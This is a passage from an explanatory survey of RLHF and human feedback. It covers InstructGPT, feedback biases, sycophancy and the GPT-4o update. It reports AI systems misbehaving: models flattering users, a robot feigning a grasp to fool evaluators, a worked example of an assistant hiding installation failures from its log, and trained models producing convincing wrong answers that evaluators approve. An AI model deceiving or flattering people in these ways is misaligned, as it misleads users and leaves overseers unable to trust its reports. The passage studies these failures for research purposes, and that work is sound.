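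The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of comparisons from that of demonstrations. The demonstration-only model was trained on the labelers' answers 16 times, while the model that reinforcement learning started from was trained on them only twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. The researchers also used the reward model to choose which version of the demonstration-only model to keep, so comparisons had some influence on that model too. Reinforcement learning used customers' prompts, whereas most of the demonstrations answered prompts that labelers had invented.

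The experiment did not isolate the effect of the written instructions. The same team, guided by OpenAI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. To find out what labelers' own judgement adds, the researchers would have needed a second group to make the same comparisons without being told to value truthfulness or harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the effect of different instructions needed more study.

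People have continued to disagree about how much comparisons add. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an Alignment Forum essay, plays down the commercial importance of comparisons on the grounds that imitation works "nearly as well". A commenter objected that ChatGPT had just been a great success and that RLHF was about the only thing separating it from GPT-3. InstructGPT's results don't settle the commercial question. They favour comparisons for labelers' overall preference, but demonstrations for avoiding invented content.

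Labelers' preferences also didn't reflect a loss of skill. SQuADv2 is a test in which a model answers questions about a passage, or says that the passage doesn't contain the answer. GPT-3 scored 64. After reinforcement learning, the largest model scored 44 without the extra term that preserves skill at predicting ordinary text, and 60 with it. Yet adding the term made little difference to labelers' preferences. The score counts words that match a reference answer, so wordier answers may account for part of the drop. Still, users presumably want an assistant to keep its reading skills, and the comparisons showed little sign of that preference. The researchers noticed the problem only because they ran separate tests.

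### Too much hedging and too little doubt

One of InstructGPT's typical mistakes shows how a preference can change between the labelers and the model. Someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict this accurately, and listed the size, weight and density of the cannonball among the factors involved. It mentioned only after this that the pumpkin might break. The researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode.

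The researchers suspected that this habit came partly from their own instructions to labelers, which said to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Labelers may then have tended to choose answers that hedged, and the reward model picked up the pattern. If so, a sensible rule about admitting real uncertainty became a reward for hedging even when the answer was fairly clear. The person who sent the medicine leaflet would have the same problem if the summary said the right dose depends on many factors when the leaflet gives the dose.

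InstructGPT's response to the question "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" was not skeptical enough. It included theories that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state or replace energy after a demanding activity. The response included a caveat that there was no hard scientific evidence for these theories, but it did not identify the question as nonsensical.

OpenAI's guidance for the final evaluations covered this kind of mistake. If a prompt asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer was supposed to reject the premise. The researchers suspected the model made this mistake because few training prompts contained a false premise. Writing a preference down for labelers doesn't help much if they can rarely apply it in the comparisons they make. The researchers thought both mistakes would become much rarer if people deliberately searched for prompts that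 made the model fail and added those to the training data.

### New labelers, other languages and code

To test whether InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of its own labelers, the researchers hired more people from the same two companies, this time without a screening test. These new labelers produced none of the training data, yet they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers.

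In another experiment, the researchers divided the original labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose other choices it had learned from. The original labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward model did nearly as well as could be expected. This is good evidence that it learned something the labelers had in common. It doesn't show that they would stand by that preference on reflection, and because they had the same employer and instructions, they might well have made the same mistakes.

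InstructGPT also followed some kinds of instructions that were very rare in its training data. More than 96% of that data was in English, but when the researchers asked in French for a French-language short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one. GPT-3 wrote several more story prompts instead. InstructGPT also explained the purpose of a list in a piece of code, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 answered the same question in about half of its attempts.

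The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred. A second frog story is at least as informative about implicit preferences. The French prompt had specified the language of the story. When a similar prompt in Swedish didn't, InstructGPT wrote the story almost entirely in English, though it called the frog a "groda". Someone who writes in Swedish usually wants a reply in Swedish and wouldn't think to say so. InstructGPT did what each prompt explicitly asked but missed this unstated preference. Two stories are weak evidence, but Ouyang and colleagues noted that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

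### How the findings have held up

InstructGPT dates from 2022 and was built on an even older model, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of current assistants. But some of its lessons have lasted. For example, Bai and colleagues found the same conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness later that year.

The result on truthfulness needs more qualification. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed that the usual combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning doesn't make language models more factually accurate, and often leads them to state more falsehoods. They found that training a model on new knowledge or unfamiliar text can encourage it to make things up. The fall in invented content from 41% to 21% is consistent with this, because Ouyang and colleagues counted inventions only in tasks where the prompt supplied the facts. For the same reason, that fall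 shouldn't be extended to questions that a model has to answer from memory.

Later tests of "InstructGPT" also need some care, because the name came to cover different models. The versions OpenAI offered to customers used the same human feedback but, according to OpenAI, a slightly different training method. Many people also assumed that a later model, text-davinci-002, was InstructGPT and had therefore been trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected that assumption. In the forum thread *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF*, one participant denied that OpenAI had lied but thought it had done little to clear up the confusion, and another admitted making the mistake. A study that used text-davinci-002 as its example of RLHF was therefore testing a different kind of training.

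## Do people choose answers they would reject on reflection?

The argument for RLHF assumes that people would stand by their choices after thinking about them. If they would reject many of those choices, feedback captures implicit preferences that they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

Researchers have found that length, neat formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user can make people more likely to choose an answer without necessarily making it better. People may still endorse these preferences on reflection. For example, someone who picks the summary of a medicine leaflet with clear headings may still be glad of the headings a week later. To show that people would reject a preference, a study also needs some evidence that they would choose differently if they looked more closely or knew what their choice would lead to.

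### What wins comparisons

Most studies of this kind test a specific suspicion, such as that people favour long answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that doesn't require researchers to guess in advance what people favour. They applied it to seven datasets of comparisons, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

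The method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's to represent how the two differ. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if it predicts where the feature appears in new pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of being chosen when the difference in length is held constant.

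These few features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Formatting was one of the most consistent features. On Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a public website where visitors vote between two answers, an answer with more headings, lists and bold type than the other had a predicted chance of winning 19 percentage points higher. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, an answer's predicted chance of winning was 48 percentage points lower when it used paragraphs instead of bullet points.

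Movva and colleagues controlled for length because earlier work had shown that it influences people's ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers' ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

On reflection, people might not reject the influence of any of these features. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose an answer, and Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features. About 60% matched at least one feature active in that pair of answers, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. So people could often name what had influenced them, and they gave it as a good reason for their choice. Explanations given on the spot are weaker evidence of what people would endorse than considered preferences are, but they are still a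 reason not to treat every such feature as a hidden bias.

Community Alignment's annotators strongly avoided answers that stressed sustainability, a 34-point effect. Yet three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that they rejected these answers because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. Each choice was reasonable, even though together they look like a bias against sustainability. The annotators would presumably object only to the general rule that a reward model might learn from their choices, that sustainability makes an answer worse.

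Answers on Chatbot Arena lost 31 points for refusing a request, and when the request was toxic, voters overwhelmingly picked the less safe answer. Movva and colleagues call these votes misaligned. But a visitor who asked for an insult and voted for the model that supplied one may fully endorse that vote on reflection, although the developer rejects the preference.

### Confidence and accuracy

There is better evidence that people prefer confident answers in a way they would not endorse on reflection. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, and the researchers estimated how much each kind lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while false statements and departures from the source text lowered it much less. Part of that difference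 may be due to measurement error, because the checkers agreed with each other less about false statements than about refusals, and noisy measurements make an effect look smaller.

In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The crowdworkers didn't see these instructions. The researchers also checked about 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked a factual error.

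| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained errors most often, but crowdworkers marked errors in them least often. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong. The figures are rough because they come from only about 60 answers per style, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 2.2% against 24.6%.

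The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have caught many of these errors. (Errors that evaluators cannot catch are a separate problem.) It is hard to believe they would defend their leaning toward answers that sound sure, since nobody wants their father to get the wrong dose because a summary sounded confident.

A smaller finding supports the same conclusion. The crowdworkers who checked answers for errors then gave each answer an overall rating, and their ratings tracked nearly every kind of error more closely than the ratings of people who hadn't seen the checklist. Working through the checklist, a mild form of reflection, changed what people rewarded, though they may also have just wanted their ratings to be consistent with the boxes they had ticked.

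Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't establish that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since good answers may come across as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They called this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many ways besides their use of human feedback.

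Instructions to evaluators can strengthen or weaken this preference for confident answers. OpenAI asked its evaluators to reward epistemic humility, which may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers looser guidance, and Movva and colleagues found that those workers were 14 percentage points less likely to choose an answer if it expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. They warned that a model trained on these choices might learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even when it is warranted.

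### Agreement with the user

Suppose the person who wants the leaflet summarised adds that ibuprofen is surely fine with these tablets. An assistant that leaves out the warning about ibuprofen to avoid contradicting them is being sycophantic, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. For example, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. Newer models have since replaced these assistants, but the paper's analysis of what causes sycophancy is still relevant.

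"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's human preference data. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted about 71% of evaluators' choices on new pairs, roughly as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance that evaluators would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest. Truthfulness also made evaluators more likely to prefer an answer.

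This analysis didn't distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with someone who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. On test examples, the model and people gave the same verdict about 92% of the time on whether an answer agreed inappropriately.

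The table shows their results in percentage points, as the share of comparisons that the more agreeable answer won minus the share it lost. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

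In most comparisons in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of that preference was for agreement the user deserved.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally like agreement. That explanation still fits part of Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favoured answers that went along with mistaken moral claims. The researchers suggest that the datasets may differ because Chatbot Arena voters may just pick the answer they like, whereas Community Alignment's procedure may prompt people to think about values. If so, the same person could reward flattery in one interface and penalise it in another, as we would expect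 if people don't endorse their own preference for flattery. But the datasets also differ in their users, topics and models, so this is only one possible explanation.

If most users in a dataset are right, answers that agree with them will mostly win for good reasons. A reward model could still learn to reward agreement itself, and it may then favor answers that agree with a user who is wrong, for example about ibuprofen.

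### How training amplifies a small leaning

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training turns a slight preference, such as one that wins 55% of comparisons, into a habit. They analysed the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, which weights each of the starting model's answers by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty weight.

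Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the starting model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Let p be the share that agree. Let E₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, E₀ the average over the correcting ones and Z the average over all of them. Then

change in the share that agree = p × (1 − p) × (E₁ − E₀) / Z

Training therefore increases agreement exactly when E₁ is greater than E₀. When the penalty is heavy and training changes the model only a little, this condition becomes that agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

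Suppose the starting model writes only agreeable or corrective answers, each half of the time, and evaluators choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With a penalty weight of 1, the trained model would give agreeable answers 55% of the time, matching the evaluators' split. With a weight of 0.1, the gap is divided by 0.1, which multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(2), from 1:1 to about 7.4:1. The trained model would then give agreeable answers 88% of the time, even though evaluators chose the corrective answer 45% of the time.

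Because of the factor p × (1 − p), training adds less agreement when the starting model almost always gives the right answer. If the model initially agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to 7%.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward gap back to the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers get the higher average reward when the log odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one are positive on average. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. For example, one agreeing answer might face ten equally likely corrections, beating nine of them 60% of the time but the tenth, an especially clear one, only 1% of the time. It would win 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log odds would be slightly below zero, so light training would make agreement rarer. Heavy training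 can instead make agreement more common even when corrections score better on average, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards may dominate E₁.

The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, and for each prompt a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

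They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one (best-of-N). With more candidates, agreement with the mistake became more common on prompts where agreement scored higher on average, and less common on the others. This supports the predicted direction of the change but doesn't test the exact formula for reinforcement learning, which assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

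Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why evaluators might favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. Evaluators may like answers that are kind to the user, or they may share the user's mistake and prefer answers that match their own view. If the second reason is important, feedback should be most sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. This is a conjecture, and the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment can't settle it, because people in both datasets started their own conversations.

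### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after giving more influence in training to users' ratings of the answers they received. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update was meant to make the model's personality more intuitive, but that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". As a result, the model became overly supportive and disingenuous.

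OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift.

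Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. These impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called that "the wrong call".

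The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The episode involved two kinds of implicit preference, which pointed in opposite directions. The testers' unease looks like a tacit preference, because they could tell that something was wrong but couldn't say what. The thumbs-up ratings may have partly reflected an unendorsed preference, a liking for agreement that users would have rejected if they had seen its effect on the model.

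The episode is limited evidence about human choices. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs data while keeping the other changes. A thumbs-up also rates a single answer rather than comparing it with an alternative, and OpenAI didn't say what the primary signal consisted of. It is also unknown whether the users who had liked the update were the ones who later complained.

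Sycophancy in a finished assistant can also have other causes, so replacing every human evaluator might not remove it. OpenAI saw some cases in which memory of the user made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a user's profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. When they trained a small model with an AI judge whose written criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with criteria that played those values down.

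### Tired or distressed evaluators

People's choices may also depend on the state they are in. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing working conditions could change what evaluators reward. They suggest, for instance, that evaluators under sustained strain might favour answers with intense emotional validation, whether or not those answers endorse the user's beliefs.

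In their model, an answer's reward depends on the evaluator's state, and the data average over the states people were in when they judged. Suppose rested evaluators are evenly split between a measured answer and an effusive one, but strained evaluators pick the effusive one 60% of the time. If half of the judgements come from strained evaluators, the effusive answer wins 55% of comparisons. This win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, the same gap that training turned into 88% of outputs in the example above.

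If evaluators' good and bad days affected their choices at random, the effects would tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but a persistent shift in one direction would remain however many judgements a developer collected. Evaluators who share an employer, a workload and a stream of disturbing material might also shift together. The usual quality check, which looks for evaluators who disagree with their colleagues, would miss a shared shift.

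Nobody has yet tested this proposal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their paper as a hypothesis with a plan for an audit and a pilot study. They make five predictions, but testing some of them would require data that only companies hold, such as how long evaluators had worked and what they had seen earlier that day. They also acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who moderate or label harmful content, and that much less is known about people who rank a chatbot's answers. A company that assigns the same workers to both tasks would be the obvious place to look for evidence.

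### Measuring and removing the biases

Defenders of RLHF can reply that if researchers can identify an unwanted bias in people's choices, developers can correct for it and still use the other information in those choices.

The most striking result in favour of this reply comes from Movva and colleagues, who found the Chatbot Arena comparisons in which voters had most clearly preferred unsafe content to a refusal. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these and trained a reward model on the edited data. On the safety section of a standard test for reward models, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Performance on other skills, such as maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. So a small, targeted edit can remove much of a bias with little effect on other skills. But the edited reward model still failed more than half of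 the safety questions, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with it.

Sharma and colleagues gave the reward model behind Claude 2 conversations in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, then used its scores to pick the best of several candidates. The chosen answers were more truthful than those the same reward model picked without the request. The reward model had evidently learned something about truthfulness from its training, but didn't fully apply it when the user's preference for truthful answers was left unstated.

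For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

penalty = β × log(E₁ / E₀), or zero if that is negative

In the 55% example, the penalty is 0.1 × log(7.4), or 0.2, which cancels the reward gap and returns the model to agreeing half the time. Of the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derived a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief.

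They didn't train a model with this correction, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. The penalty also requires knowing which beliefs are false and having a reliable detector of agreement. Agreement can be subtle, as when a summary never says that ibuprofen is safe but leaves out the warning, and a model in training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Even a perfect version would only hold sycophancy at its starting level, so the model in the example would still endorse half of the false beliefs it encountered.

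A similar limit applies to a method for repeated rounds of training, in which a model writes new answers, a reward model or the model itself picks the winners, and the model then trains on them. A favoured style can become more dominant with each round. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often features such as conciseness or vividness decided the original comparisons, and kept those proportions fixed in later rounds. The model drifted less, and its answers showed less length bias, which the method wasn't designed to address. But keeping the proportions fixed preserves whatever leanings the original evaluators had, including any they would reject on reflection.

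Someone also has to decide which preferences to remove, and the comparisons alone can't be used to decide this because they record only which response won. Movva and colleagues reversed votes against refusals because they judged those votes unsafe. They left the preference for bullet points over paragraphs in place because they considered it a matter of taste. An estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, and the researchers showed that a model could adjust the format for each person. Both decisions seem sensible, but each relied on a standard from outside the data. Annotators could supply that standard if developers showed them the pattern in their choices and asked whether they stood by it.

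## What is learned when evaluators cannot check the answer?

A labeler comparing two summaries of a medicine leaflet wants the one with the right dose, and would still want it on reflection. But the leaflet is long, and the labeler may have only a few minutes and no medical training. If they can't tell which dose is right, they have to go by something they can see, such as how careful each summary looks. The reward model is then trained on a choice based on appearance, although the labeler wanted the summary with the right dose.

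OpenAI ran into this problem in 2017, in the same project as the backflip. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators wanted a real grasp and chose the clips that seemed to show one, but from that angle they couldn't tell a real grasp from an apparent one.

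OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The researchers could do this because they had noticed the false grasp and could work out what information the evaluators lacked. It is harder to know what evaluators have missed in a long summary or a complicated program.

### A theory of partly hidden behaviour

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem mathematically. In its model, the evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about the rest. The evaluator then compares two attempts by how good each one probably was. These choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with each attempt's expected value under those beliefs replacing its true value. The other assumptions are generous, since the model has a single evaluator whose preferences never change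 and whose choices follow the formula exactly.

With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then favours whatever policy looks best on average to this evaluator. For any attempt, the evaluator's error is one of the following:

overestimation = apparent value − true value, or zero if that is negative

underestimation = true value − apparent value, or zero if that is negative

Lang and colleagues used these errors to define two faults, neither of which requires the system to intend anything. Both definitions compare a policy with the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy and it looks better to them. It shows overjustification if evaluators underestimate it less than they underestimate the best policy but it is actually worse.

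In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install a second program called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also make the attempt in a way that keeps any failure out of the log. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so suppose that a hidden failure subtracts 6. But it leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, so the evaluator cannot tell the two apart from the log.

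Suppose CUDA installs successfully half of the time, and an evaluator who sees no message about it thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure. A hidden failure has a true value of 1 − 6 = −5. To the evaluator, though, the log is equally likely to mean −5 or 1, so it looks like −2. The policy of hiding failures therefore has

true value = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3

apparent value = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5

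A policy that tries openly, without hiding failures, is worth 3.5, and evaluators also rate it 3.5 because they can see what happened in the log. RLHF would instead select a policy that hides failures, which is deceptive inflation.

Now suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. The table gives the values for both cases.

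| After installing the drivers | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide any failure | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case the assistant should stop, but an evaluator this suspicious would judge stopping very harshly. RLHF would choose the open attempt, which will probably fail but leaves no doubt about what happened. This is overjustification, and a milder example would be a leaflet summary that quotes the source for every sentence. The quotes reassure the labeler but make the summary too long for the father to read.

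Suspicion caused the problem in the second case, but more of it would have helped in the first, where hiding a failure has no advantage once the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these faults must occur whenever RLHF ranks a worse policy above the best one, provided that the same behaviour always produces the same observations. On average, a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its overestimation minus its underestimation. If a policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, this difference must be larger than it is for the best policy, so the worse policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The same problem affects DPO, which learns from the same choices.

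### Correcting for what evaluators saw

Developers who know what evaluators saw and believed could account for this when they fit the reward. Lang and colleagues showed that this works if only one set of values would produce the evaluator's choices, ignoring any constant added to all the values. Otherwise, even unlimited comparisons leave the true values ambiguous.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide a failure, so we can infer only the average value of these two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 10 and 10 fit the choices as well as −980 for success when the assistant was not set to hide a failure and 1,000 for success when it was. A system trained on the second pair would learn to suppress error messages. In a similar example, where a successful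 installation is the outcome that leaves no message, we can recover the true values from the choices.

Lang and colleagues also simulated four cases in which standard RLHF failed to find the best policy. Accounting for the evaluator's limited view fixed three of them, although they attributed one of these successes to luck because the theory had predicted ambiguity. It did not fix the first case in the table, where the assistant still hid its failures.

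This correction would be difficult to use. A developer could record which pages of a leaflet a labeler opened, but would also need to know what the labeler assumed about the skipped pages, and people's assumptions differ. Small mistakes about those assumptions do only limited harm when the choices are otherwise unambiguous. But in a complicated task, people don't form beliefs about every hidden detail, so Lang and colleagues suggested modelling only what evaluators expect about the features that matter to them.

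### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested human evaluators on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a problem, and could run the program and write their own tests.

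The evaluators were 35 freelancers with experience in reading and question-answering, and ten students who knew Python. They earned more for correct verdicts, so they had a reason to judge accurately.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with each of two reward models, one fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena and the other to people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This resembled how their evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study.

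Reinforcement learning barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved more of their answers. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after this training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
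| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer checking programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. According to Wen and colleagues, after training, the reading model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and the programming model's wrong programs were harder to read.

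In ordinary overoptimisation, people can often see that the high-scoring answers are bad. Here the evaluators' approval rose too, so a developer relying on human ratings would have concluded that the models had improved. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

Other work supports parts of this account. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), rationales written by a language model shifted people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, an increase of 48%. The answers also contained more unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and statements that were true but misleading. These counts of misleading language don't show how many readers it misled.

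### A dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their results as a consequence of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

During training on the reading task, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so the reward couldn't depend on whether the answer matched it. Since the model could also rarely work out the right answer, it had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

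Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with the complete passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% with roughly the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but removed most of the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text made a large difference.

They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The retrained model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody measured whether its wrong answers had become more convincing. The programming experiment had milder flaws. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues said in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws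 explained most of the effect there. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question how far standard training with paid annotators leads models to do so.

Wen's team replied in the forum version that cutting text is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may still have to do it. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

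Given that reply, the experiment is a reasonable test of the situation in Lang and colleagues' theory, where the source of the reward can't check the facts. The evaluators also made real errors, whatever caused the models to produce such convincing answers. But Chandna and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat the table as an estimate of what RLHF does when the model and the reward model can both read the source.

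### Giving evaluators help

Defenders of RLHF can reply that evaluators can have help judging an answer. They could use a second model's critique to notice that a summary leaves out the ibuprofen warning, or read a debate between two models over which summary is more accurate. This is a version of Leike and colleagues' proposal to have AI systems help people evaluate harder tasks.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports 507 human judgements about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement. In one condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again. In another condition, they questioned a single adviser that defended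 one statement, which could be the false one. The researchers balanced each condition so that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

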